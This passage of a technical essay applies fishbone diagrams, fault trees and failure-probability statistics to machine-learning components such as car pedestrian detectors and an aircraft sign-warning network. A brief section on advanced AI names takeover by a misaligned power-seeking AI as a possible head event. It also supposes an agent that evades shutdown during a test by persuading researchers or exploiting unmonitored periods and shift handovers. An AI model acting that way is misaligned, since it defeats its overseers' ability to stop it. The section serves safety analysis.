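*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) shows what tends to end up on the missing "model" rib. It scores possible causes of failure by multiplying ratings for how often they occur, how severe they are and how hard they are to detect. A network failure gets 16, a wrong data format 6 and a hardware failure 5. "Non-robust model" gets 240, so the cause that most needs attention is also the least helpful to an engineer deciding what to fix. The category "AI Logic & Behavior" in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding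 Tools* (2026), for causes intrinsic to the model, could easily fill up with similarly vague entries.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build agents, has stricter rules that investigators could copy. Its reviewers may blame the model's reasoning only if the relevant information reached the model and the rule was correctly written into the agent. They must also identify the design weakness that let the error through. They may use the category "other" only for a specific defect, never because evidence is missing. On a fishbone diagram, anything that doesn't meet these rules can go in a box labelled "unexplained" beside the fish.

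Using a language model to do the sorting does not remove the problem. *MAESTRO* (2026) had several models judge the same failures from the final response and the correct answer, and the models' answers differed on the detailed causes.

### Fishbones for advanced AI

Koessler and Schuett recommend fishbone diagrams to companies trying to build AI that matches people across most mental tasks, mainly because the method is quick and works backward from an event. They use it to predict failures. The head of the diagram might be "takeover by a misaligned power-seeking AI" or a less extreme event such as "AI system has situational awareness", which means roughly that the system understands what it is and whether people are testing it. They also suggest using the steps of development, in order, as the ribs. This is an older version of the diagram that suits a long training process.

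They acknowledge that the method cannot represent feedback loops, such as competition between companies, and that a team that omits a category will miss the causes in it. They also note that asking why may produce nothing new from people who have already thought about a problem for years. A head as broad as "takeover" makes this worse, because there is no evidence yet to rule out any rib.

The most practical example is an agent that avoids being shut down during a test. One rib of the diagram covers the researchers, whom the agent might persuade, and another covers the test procedure, including unmonitored periods and shift handovers. If an agent evaded a shutdown, investigators could start with the staff rota and the log for that hour.

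## Fault-tree events for a component that fails without breaking

The detector's branch of the car's fault tree stops at M, "the detector misses the pedestrian". An analyst could add "a seal leaks" or "a wire breaks" under the neighbouring event, "the brake actuator fails", but no part of the detector broke. It ran the network its engineers had installed, on working hardware, and gave the wrong answer.

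Carmakers have a separate standard for failures of this kind. The older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, which include random hardware failures and mistakes in design or code that make a system depart from its intended behaviour. It assumes that the intended behaviour is itself safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that remain when nothing malfunctions. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies. A specification insufficiency is a gap or mistake in what people decided the system should do, and a performance insufficiency is a limit on what a component can do. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) gives an example of each: a motorway pilot that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits that sign, and a radar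 whose range is too short.

ISO accepts that one could call these insufficiencies systematic faults, but treats them separately because engineers need different measures against them. A programmer can find a coding mistake by reading the code, but a detector that performs poorly at dusk may have no such mistake.

Insufficiencies seem to be more common than faults in self-driving cars. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, sorted more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which a test car in California stopped driving itself. Insufficiencies caused five times as many of these cases as faults did. The ratio is rough, because some companies described the causes in much more detail than others, but a fault tree that contained only faults would still leave out many failures.

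### From an insufficiency to an injury

ISO 21448 has its own causal chain. For the collision at dusk, it runs as follows:

1. **A component has an insufficiency.** The detector is poor at recognising people in dark clothes at dusk, and has been since the day of its installation.
2. **A triggering condition activates it.** This is a condition in the surroundings that exposes the weakness. Here, a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk.
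3. **The component gives a wrong output.** The detector reports no pedestrian.
4. **The vehicle behaves hazardously.** The car does not brake. A wrong output is not always enough for this, since a car with a working radar as well might have braked anyway.
5. **The scene allows harm.** The pedestrian is in the car's path. The same miss would have hurt nobody if the pedestrian had stayed on the pavement.
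6. **Nobody regains control in time.** The driver does not brake, and the pedestrian cannot jump clear.

The chain can require several conditions at once. In ISO's example, a motorway assistant steers the car while the driver supervises, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the assistant steer wrongly, the driver is inattentive, and another condition stops the camera from detecting the inattention.

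### An AND gate in place of the leaf

An analyst can now replace the basic event M with a small tree:

- **The detector misses the pedestrian.** OR gate:
  - The detector malfunctions, for example because of a memory fault.
  - An insufficiency meets its triggering condition. AND gate:
    - The detector is poor at recognising people in dark clothes at dusk (I₁).
    - The pedestrian is wearing dark clothes and crossing at dusk (C₁).
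  - The same again for every other known pair (I₂ and C₂, and so on).

In the notation used for the car's first tree, with F for the malfunction, this is M = F + I₁ · C₁ + I₂ · C₂ + …

The insufficiency I₁ is a fixed property of the network, either present in this version or absent, so it has no failure rate. The gate's probability depends on how often the car meets the condition C₁. If two in every 1,000 pedestrians fit C₁ and the detector misses all of them, this pair contributes 0.002 to the probability of a miss.

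The inputs to an AND gate must also be enough, together, to cause the event above them. "It was dusk" does not meet this requirement, because the detector in the earlier retraining example missed only 30 of 200 pedestrians at dusk. The analyst has to add whatever distinguished those 30, such as dark clothes or a cluttered background, or state that the inputs cause the event only with some probability.

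Splitting the leaf also shows two remedies that the single event "the detector failed" does not. Engineers can address the insufficiency by retraining the detector, or they can keep the car away from the condition by narrowing its operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the system to work.

ISO 21448 traces the cause back to the component's insufficiency but does not explain in any detail how a network came to have it. ISO/PAS 8800, the source of the root cause classes mentioned under fishbone diagrams, extends the causal chain back into the AI system. In UL's example, an inadequate specification leads to training data that lack a certain kind of animal, so the network cannot recognise it. When the animal appears on the road, it is the triggering condition, and the network misses it or mistakes it for something else. A fault tree could place "the specification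 did not mention this animal" and "the training images did not contain it" under I without changing C.

### MoSAFE and errors over time

A car's detector receives many images a second, and a single miss rarely matters because the car can brake a little harder afterwards. The event "the detector misses the pedestrian" is therefore too crude for a serious analysis. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) builds fault trees whose events are patterns of errors over time. An analyst uses the paper's MoSAFE method to find these patterns before deployment, starting from a dangerous movement of the car and reasoning back through its software.

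In the main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Without a failure, the car brakes gently at 1 m/s² and stops after 15 seconds, 5 metres short of the vehicle. The hazardous behaviour is an interruption in braking, during which the car may speed up. Afterwards it brakes harder to compensate, up to a limit of 8 m/s². If the interruption lasts too long, even braking at that limit cannot prevent a collision.

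Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate the shortest total interruption that could produce a crash of each severity. They divide the 15 seconds into 150 steps of a tenth of a second, which gives the last column.

| Severity class | Impact speed | Interruption needed | Fewest interrupted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0: no injuries | Up to 19 km/h | 1.97 seconds | 19 |
| S1: light or moderate injuries | 19 to 28 km/h | Over 2.29 seconds | 23 |
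| S2: severe injuries, survival probable | 28 to 37 km/h | Over 2.76 seconds | 28 |
| S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | 37 to 54 km/h | Over 3.57 seconds | 36 |

The paper's definitions give 36 for the last figure, but a later passage gives 35. The timings support 36, because 35 steps last only 3.5 seconds.

These are lower limits. Fewer than 19 interrupted steps cannot cause a collision in this scenario, whenever they occur, but 19 or more might be harmless if they come early enough. In one of the paper's simulated approaches, two interruptions totalling about 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 metres per second. A single interruption at the worst moment has the same result if it lasts only 2.39 seconds.

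The analyst next looks for errors inside the software that could cause such an interruption. They go through the components in reverse order and determine which errors in each component's input would produce the bad output. Computer scientists call the complete set of such inputs the weakest precondition.

- **From the vehicle to the tracker.** The planner, which decides how hard to brake, receives the distance to the obstacle from the tracker. At any step where the tracker reports no obstacle, the planner does not brake. So braking lapses for 19 steps if the tracker loses the stationary vehicle for 19 steps.
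- **From the tracker to the detector.** The tracker combines detections from successive frames, and keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it several times in a row. It can therefore hide misses but never adds any. For the tracker to lose the vehicle for 19 steps, the detector must miss it in at least 19 frames. The reverse does not hold, since 19 scattered misses might not make the tracker lose the vehicle at all.
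- **From the detector to the image.** Here the reasoning stops.

The resulting tree is a single line:

- **Top event: braking lapses in at least 19 of 150 steps.**
  - The tracker loses the stationary vehicle in at least 19 of 150 steps.
    - The detector misses the vehicle in at least 19 of 150 frames (necessary, but not always sufficient).

Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw the last link with a different arrow, because an ordinary gate would mean that the misses always cause the loss. If the car might also underestimate its own speed and so brake too gently, the tree needs a second branch.

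### Why the reasoning stops at the network

The planner and tracker are conventional programs, so engineers can describe exactly what each does in this scenario and check that description against the code. They usually cannot do either for a network that reads images, so they cannot work backwards from "19 misses" to the set of image sequences that would cause them.

Engineers therefore turn to testing. They divide the conditions that affect the sensors into groups, for example by type of vehicle, road layout and weather. They run recorded drives from each group through the detector, count how often the 19-miss pattern identified by backward reasoning occurs, and weight the results by how often cars encounter each group of conditions.

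An average miss rate would be a poor basis for a fault-tree event because it doesn't show how the misses are distributed. In the worked example for ISO/PAS 8800, Hawkins requires a component to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Suppose a detector for stationary vehicles also succeeds in 95 per cent of frames, and so misses 150 frames over 20 approaches of 150 frames each. If the misses are spread evenly, each approach has seven or eight and none can end in a collision. If they all fall in one approach, the detector never finds the vehicle and the car hits it at full speed. The second case is quite plausible, because successive frames look alike and a network that misses an odd-looking trailer in one frame may well miss it in the next.

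Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked their reasoning on a complete self-driving program in a detailed simulator. The approach was shorter, at 56 frames, and they adjusted the model to this car's reactions. The model predicted 16 or fewer misses would be safe, nine of which the tracker would cover. They deleted between 23 and 27 consecutive detections at the worst moment and ran the simulation 100 times for each number. The car never crashed with 23 deletions, crashed in 17 per cent of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost sight of the obstacle.

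They then treat 24 misses as the danger point. That limit is less secure than 16, because no collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. An engineer who wants a guarantee should keep the model's figure of 16, as long as the model describes the car correctly.

The method also requires that people can interpret what one component passes to the next. In a system that consists mainly of neural networks, one network may pass the next a long list of numbers with no agreed meaning, so the analyst cannot define an event like "the tracker loses the vehicle". Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their backward reasoning does not apply to such systems. The analyst would have to stop at the behaviour of the whole car.

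### Hands-off driving on the wrong road

A component can matter to safety even if an ISO 26262 assessment has set no safety requirements for it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, 2026) analyses a motorway-only feature that steers the car while the driver's hands are off the wheel, though the driver remains responsible. In the scenario, the car is on a similar road close to a motorway. Its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

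ISO 26262 rates a hazard by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can control the hazard). The researchers rated this one 2 on all three scales, which gives it the label QM, for quality management, meaning that ordinary good engineering is enough. They recorded the hazard as not relevant to safety because the driver is responsible for using the feature on the right roads. An exposure rating one step higher would have put the hazard in the lowest of the four safety classes.

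ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk at the same severity and controllability. The researchers therefore drew a cause tree, a diagram that breaks a hazard into causes that engineers can link to particular situations and then test. They used it to trace the collision to a latent learning problem in the perception software. For the rest of the example, they assumed the risk was too high and added a requirement that the car use diverse sensing methods to confirm which road it is on.

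"A latent learning problem" is not a good place to stop, for the same reasons as "the model learned it". The scenario contains enough detail for something better:

- **Top event: the car leaves its lane and collides while hands-off driving is active outside its permitted roads.** AND gate:
  - The software places the car on the motorway. AND gate:
    - It cannot reliably distinguish a motorway from a similar road nearby.
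    - The car is on such a road.
  - The driver accepts the offer.
  - The car computes a wrong path for this road.
  - The driver does not correct the steering in time.

With this version, engineers know to test the feature on roads beside motorways. It also shows that the safety argument behind the QM label relied on the driver to break the chain at two points. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that this reliance is unrealistic, because drivers may not know which roads the feature is for, and the car's offer of the feature suggests that the current road is one of them. The case is a prediction, and they report no collision.

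### Using the gate after an accident

An investigator instead starts with one miss that has already happened, and should first check whether the detector malfunctioned. Because the network is deterministic, engineers can run the recorded images through the same version on hardware known to work. If it misses the pedestrian again, the miss belongs in the branch for insufficiencies. If it finds the pedestrian, something else was different in the car. In simulations, Fu and colleagues saw objects go missing because an overloaded graphics processor had dropped a video frame, a problem that more training images of pedestrians would not have fixed.

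The investigator may also be able to tell from the log whether the misses could have caused the collision. Suppose a car hits a stationary vehicle in circumstances that match the 150-step scenario, and its log contains 11 missed detections. The misses alone cannot explain the crash, so the investigator should examine the speed estimate, the planner and the brakes. If the log contains 25 misses, they might explain the crash, and the investigator can check by putting them into the model at the times they occurred and seeing whether the car could still have stopped.

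Investigators next list the conditions that were present, using video, weather data, maps and witnesses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort conditions by whether they affect what the sensors receive and whether they affect the harm. An obstacle's colour may affect the camera image but makes no difference to the crash. Road grip affects the stopping distance but, in their example, not the image. The obstacle's presence affects both the image and the harm. Only a condition that affects what the sensors receive can have triggered a miss, so poor grip belongs elsewhere in the tree.

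However, a feature's presence in the scene does not show that it contributed to the miss. If the pedestrian was carrying a large red umbrella, an investigator could easily blame it because it is the most striking thing in the video, but almost every scene contains something unusual. An investigator who looks for 20 independent features, each present in 5 per cent of scenes, has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one, even in a scene where the detector worked perfectly. The insufficiency is just as easy to invent afterwards, since anyone who has noticed the umbrella can claim that the detector is weak on umbrellas. The umbrella and the supposed weakness explain the accident only if they also predict other misses.

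The best test changes one condition and leaves everything else alone. Conrad and Schildbach illustrate the idea with two versions of a drive in a car whose radar has too narrow a view for bends. In one version nothing triggers the weakness and the car drives normally. In the other there is a slow car ahead on a bend, which the radar detects too late. For the umbrella, investigators could edit the recorded images:

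| Version of the images | Detector's response | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Misses the pedestrian | The miss is repeatable |
| Umbrella removed | Misses the pedestrian | The umbrella was not necessary for the miss |
| Umbrella kept, scene brightened | Finds the pedestrian | The light mattered |
| A litter bin removed in the same way | Misses the pedestrian | The editing itself does not change the result |

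These invented results would rule out the umbrella and leave the light as the main suspected cause. A graded version of the test shows how much of a condition the detector can tolerate. In Hawkins's example, engineers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images of road signs to simulate fog. The chosen model meets its accuracy requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. If an accident happened in fog, an investigator could estimate where that fog lay on the scale, though artificial haze may differ from real fog in ways that affect a network's output.

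Editing an image does not always work, because, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out, the trigger may be the object's surroundings, a pattern of noise or a general look that nobody can describe, and it may be impossible to produce an image that differs only in that respect. Investigators can then compare groups of real images. If the detector misses 31 of 200 people with umbrellas and 30 of 200 without, photographed in the same light, the umbrella made little or no difference. The images must be new, because investigators cannot confirm an idea using the same accident they drew it from.

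Until someone has run such a test, the report should use the standard's cautious wording. ISO calls a functional insufficiency "potential" when nobody has yet established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and it also uses the word for triggering conditions.

### The conditions nobody listed

A fault tree built from pairs of insufficiencies and conditions covers only the pairs that engineers list, and no list for a public road can be complete. An engineer can list fog, glare and dark clothes, but not every costume, reflection and half-hidden pushchair that could appear in front of a camera. Omitting pairs makes the calculated probability of a missed detection too low, and the diagram does not show that any were omitted.

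ISO 21448 allows for the list being incomplete. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and has a separate clause on evaluating the unknown ones. In effect, it asks developers to reduce the number of unknown hazards and measure the remaining risk. Developers set a limit for that risk, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres, and use tests to judge whether the car meets it. The 2022 edition also added a clause on monitoring cars after their release.

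Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary for showing that a car is safe. In their view, it is enough to measure how often dangerous error patterns occur in each group of conditions, whatever causes them, and known triggers are mainly useful for choosing the groups.

This is a strong argument when deciding whether to release a car, but it mostly shifts the problem to finding patterns within each group. Suppose the detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians in the group "city street, dry, night". The misses could be scattered across all sorts of people, or they could be every person in a wheelchair. Only someone who thought of wheelchairs, or searched the misses for a common feature, would know. If the test drives included no wheelchair users, the 1 per cent figure does not cover them.

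An investigator needs more than a rate, because a rate doesn't explain the accident or show what to change. The investigator's list is much shorter, since it has to cover only the conditions in one recorded scene. It can still omit the real trigger, so the tree should include a branch for "a condition not yet identified", which should stay open until a test supports another branch. Once a test confirms a new trigger, the manufacturer has to consider every car running the same version of the network, because they all have the same insufficiency.

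## Putting a failure probability on a neural network

To calculate how likely the car is to hit a pedestrian, an analyst needs the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian. The usual calculation for random hardware failures cannot provide this probability because the detector is deterministic.

The detector can still have a probability of failure, because nobody knows which image it will receive next. The randomness is in the inputs. Ganesh Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, uses this definition in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*:

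P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here x is a possible input and P(x) is the probability that it comes next. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The analyst therefore adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. For a detector that could only ever receive five images, the sum might look like this:

| Image | Detector's answer | Probability in summer | Probability in winter |
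|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | Right | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | Right | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| E | Wrong | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Probability of failure** | | **0.05** | **0.25** |

The network fails five times as often in winter, even though nobody has changed it. A failure probability therefore applies to a network under particular conditions of use, and a supplier's figure is incomplete without them.

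Nobody can write out the table for real images. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* points out that engineers can never fully know the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. The distribution also drifts. Pai treats the probability as constant only while the mix of inputs stays stable, and *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for drift while the system runs.

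### A No Entry sign in 12 frames

Pai works through an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network looks for the sign in each frame, and a simple program counts the detections. The pilots should see the sign anyway, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allows a probability of 0.0004 per flight for missed signs. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves this to get a target of 0.0002 per taxi operation with a sign present, or one missed sign in 5,000.

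An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. The system has to work from at most 85 metres away, so the network has a little over a second, or 12 frames, to find the sign.

The program confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the 12 frames. The warning fails if the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each frame with the same probability p, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the probability of a missed sign:

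P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m from 7 to 12

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose the m missed frames. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The other five terms add about 0.000003, for a total of 0.00005. A network that misses one frame in ten would miss one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the target rate. A miss probability of about 0.124 per frame would just meet the target.

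Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, and works out how many test images would show that the true rate is close to the measured one. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001 is the accepted chance of a larger error. These values require 26,393 images. A network with a measured miss rate of 0.1 on those images could have a true miss rate of 0.112, for which the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 0.0001, half the target.

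Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the data, so it requires more images than necessary. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would require about 6,800. Both figures are valid only if the images are independent and representative of the conditions of use. Taking 26,393 frames from about 2,200 filmed approaches would not give independent images, because the 12 frames from each approach are nearly identical.

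The braking system comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. According to Pai, they required five detections and used the Poisson distribution rather than the binomial to calculate a permitted miss rate of 0.19 per frame. The binomial formula gives 0.0004 for those settings, twice the target. Pai also corrects their fault tree, which treated a missing warning as the same event as losing the warning system. A warning can be missing while every part of the system is running, and this is the case to expect with a learned component.

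### When the frames fail together

The binomial result depends on the frames failing independently. But misses tend to come together, as in the example of the stationary vehicle, and Pai concedes that the frames break this assumption.

The effect is enormous. In every row of this table, the network misses 10 per cent of frames overall:

| How the misses fall | Probability of a missed sign | Compared with the target |
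|---|---|---|
| Evenly, with one or two in each approach | 0 | Met |
| Independently | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| In all 12 frames for one sign in 100, and independently in 9 per cent of frames for the rest | 0.01 | 50 times |
| In all 12 frames for one sign in ten | 0.1 | 500 times |
| In exactly seven frames for 17 signs in 100, and never for the rest | 0.17 | 850 times |

A test that only counts missed frames cannot distinguish these networks. Correcting Dmitriev and colleagues' formula changed the answer by a factor of two, but dropping the independence assumption can change it by a factor of thousands.

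Pai replies that the binomial model is for setting requirements and that engineers must not use it to verify them. For that, they have to test the finished system on real sequences of dependent frames. This part of the reply is sound, because the requirements still include the original target of 0.0002 per taxi operation, and a large enough test on whole approaches would expose a network that loses one sign in ten.

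The requirements do not guarantee that the target is met, although Pai also argues that they meet it "by construction", because random misses lie somewhere between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. The network in the fourth row meets the requirement of 0.1 per frame, but its probability of missing a sign is 500 times the permitted value. A network can also be safe without meeting the per-frame requirement, since one that missed exactly six frames in every approach would never miss a sign. The figure of 0.1 is a reasonable training goal, but it is not evidence that the warning system is safe.

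A limit on the misses within one sequence would help more. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* suggests that requirements can cap the number of successive errors. Pai sets a tolerable miss ratio of 0.187 per sequence, which allows two misses in 12. As a strict limit, this would rule out the bottom three rows of the table. But it would also reject the network with independent misses that the binomial model describes, because that network has three or more misses in 11 per cent of approaches.

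### How much testing a claim needs

Engineers can avoid the problem of dependent frames by counting missed signs instead. They then need to know how many approaches to test. If the probability of missing a sign is p, the chance of no misses in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so a team that sees no misses in n independent approaches can say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a miss is below 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

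| Limit to demonstrate | Trials without a failure, 95 per cent confidence | Trials without a failure, 99 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.0002 (the No Entry sign) | 15,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, uses the same multiples in a table reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022).

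A network that meets the target can still fail such a test. If its true probability of missing a sign were 0.00005, a quarter of the target, it would miss at least one sign in 53 per cent of tests with 15,000 approaches. After one miss, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team would need roughly 23,700 approaches in total, with no second miss, to demonstrate the target.

The approaches have to be independent too. Driving past the same ten signs 1,500 times each gives 15,000 approaches but very little information about an eleventh sign.

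A test result also applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor point out that engineers who fix a fault and continue testing have to start counting again, and the same is true after retraining. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A network whose failure probability is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so if a team tries up to ten such versions on fresh tests and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing one is about 40 per cent. Retraining on the failures and reusing the same test images would be worse, because the network could learn those images.

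Testing is impractical for showing that a failure probability is very small. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, considers random testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, but calculates that testing to one in a billion would take 114,000 years. That is a billion hours, and the 3/n rule requires three times as many. Yet the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on system safety, sets the limit for catastrophic failures at about one in a billion flight hours. It also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Testing could therefore support the claim in Pai's example, where a pilot is watching for the sign, but not the claim that one network can safely be the only thing preventing a crash. A second network helps only to the extent that the two fail on different inputs.

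### Weighting tests by conditions of use

Test results give the right failure probability only if the test inputs resemble the inputs the network receives in use. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile.

In an earlier example, the car's detector missed 30 of 200 pedestrians at dusk and 6 of 200 by day. Together that is 36 misses in 400, or 9 per cent, which is the right figure only if the car meets half of its pedestrians at dusk. If it meets a tenth of them at dusk and the rest by day, the figure is 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.042, or 4.2 per cent. Engineers often collect equal numbers of images from each group so that a network learns to handle all of them, so a raw average over those images is a poor estimate of the failure probability.

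Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend this weighting to very small groups of inputs. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Use operating data to estimate how often an input falls into each cell.
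3. Sample inputs from each cell and measure the share that the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency, and add up the results.

The paper demonstrates its method on a network that sorts points on a square into two classes, using 62,500 cells. The unweighted average of the cells' error rates is 0.0030, but the weighted average is 0.0049, because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where points are also most common. The paper gives an upper confidence limit of 0.004899, only just above the estimate. This looks like a mistake, because the stated variance of 0.000004 and the paper's formula give a limit of about 0.0088.

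The method is weakest in cells without data, where Dong and colleagues treat the network's own most frequent answer as correct. If the network gets a whole cell wrong, the method records it as nearly perfect there. This may partly explain why the estimate of 0.0049 is so far below the 0.018 error rate on ordinary test data. The assumption fails in regions where the network performs very badly, and those are the regions most likely to cause an accident. The researchers acknowledge this failure and suggest paying people to label inputs in those regions.

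Photographs have too many possible cells to check them all, so the researchers compress each image into a few numbers with a second neural network, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and test a random sample of cells. The result then depends on how well the second network preserves what matters in the image.

They also connect the method to a fault tree. In their simulated example, an underwater vehicle inspects pipes and other equipment. The top event is that the vehicle comes too close to the equipment, and misclassifying an object is one of the basic events. The permitted probability for that basic event has to come from a target for the whole vehicle. They propose using the performance record of human divers and remote operators, but note that such data may be lacking.

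### The case against a number for software

Aviation has traditionally not assigned failure probabilities to software. DO-178C, its main software standard, states that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a post on a system safety mailing list, says that older guidance allowed a manufacturer to propose and justify a reliability model, but that DO-178C dropped that passage.

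Manufacturers instead follow a development process whose strictness depends on how much harm a fault could do. FAA guidance makes the same distinction, defining a design mistake as a possible cause of failure but not as a failure itself. Pai's fault tree departs from this practice only for the learned component. It includes a probability for that component but leaves out mistakes in the conventional software that decides whether to issue a warning.

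Daniels and Tudor defend the traditional view. The statistical methods assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, and Daniels and Tudor give two examples where this is badly wrong. One program keeps a count that returns to zero after 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and then fails. Another mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then failed on 29 February 2020.

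Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor quote and dispute, accept that a program always fails in the same way in exactly the same circumstances. But they argue that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, and Pai's formula uses the same reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) add that process-based assurance leads to a probability anyway, because its checks give people confidence that faults are rare, from which they infer that failures will be rare too.

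The example of the counter does not apply to a network like Pai's detector, whose answer depends only on the current image. Daniels and Tudor allow that the assumption of a constant probability may hold for a simple program without memory. It fits an AI agent much less well, since every step adds to the text that the model reads next. The 29 February example, however, applies to any network. A detector tested only from March to November has not been tested in snow, however many hours it has run.

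The traditional alternative also works less well for a learned component. Daniels and Tudor's best evidence for it is that, in nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any passenger airliner to software that failed to implement its requirements under DO-178B or its successor. That record depends on engineers writing down what the software should do and checking the code against it. Engineers usually cannot do either for a network that reads images, so such a network needs statistical evidence more than ordinary software does. The defensible course is to state a failure probability with its conditions of use and the number of independent trials behind it, and not to claim a lower probability than those trials can support.

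### What one accident shows about the number

After an accident, the failure probability to quote is usually the one for the conditions at the time, not the average. In the example above, the car's detector misses 4.2 per cent of pedestrians overall but 15 per cent at dusk. If the accident happened at dusk, the higher figure is the one to use in judging whether the manufacturer should have let the car drive itself in that light. Aviation targets are averages too. FAA guidance divides the expected number of failures by the total flying hours of all aircraft of a type. A warning system could meet a target of one missed sign in 5,000 and still miss the same sign at one airport every time an aircraft approached it.

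An investigator can narrow the conditions too far. Going from "dusk" to "dusk and a dark coat" may reveal something useful, but narrowing to the exact image gives a failure probability of 1, which only repeats that the detector missed. Narrower conditions also leave fewer images, so the estimate becomes less certain. With 30 misses in 200 images, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 21 per cent, but with 3 misses in 8 it runs from 9 to 76 per cent. A sensible place to stop is the narrowest set of conditions that somebody could have recognised beforehand and that has enough images to estimate a rate.

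A single failure rarely disproves the manufacturer's claim. If the warning system misses one sign in 5,000, as claimed, a fleet that has passed 5,000 signs has a 63 per cent chance of having missed at least one. Exactly one miss in 5,000 signs is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.000005 to 0.0011. The claim would look much weaker if the miss had come within the fleet's first 100 signs, because the chance of that is only 2 per cent if the claim is true. Bayesian methods can combine this evidence with an earlier estimate of the failure probability.

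The frame-by-frame log of the same failure can be far more informative. If the frames were independent and the network missed each with probability 0.1, about 93 per cent of missed signs would involve exactly seven missed frames, and only about one in 50 million would involve all 12. So if an investigator finds that all 12 frames were missed, and a replay confirms that the camera was working and the network made the mistake, the independence assumption is almost certainly wrong. Any failure probability the manufacturer calculated from separate frames is then unsupported, and the investigator should ask for the results of tests on whole approaches.

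## Redundant models that fail together

An obvious remedy for an unreliable network is to add another one. Suppose the car gets a second detector from a different supplier, and brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian. Automatic braking now misses a pedestrian only if both detectors do, so an AND gate over two events, M₁ and M₂, replaces M in the fault tree. If each detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

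It is easy to make a large mistake at an AND gate, because the result depends heavily on whether failures coincide. Under an OR gate this hardly matters, since the chance that at least one of these detectors misses is always between 0.01 and 0.02. The chance that both miss ranges from 0, if they never miss the same person, to 0.01, if they always do, as with two copies of one deterministic network. For those copies, multiplying the two miss probabilities gives 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of 100, and the fault tree diagram would not show the error.

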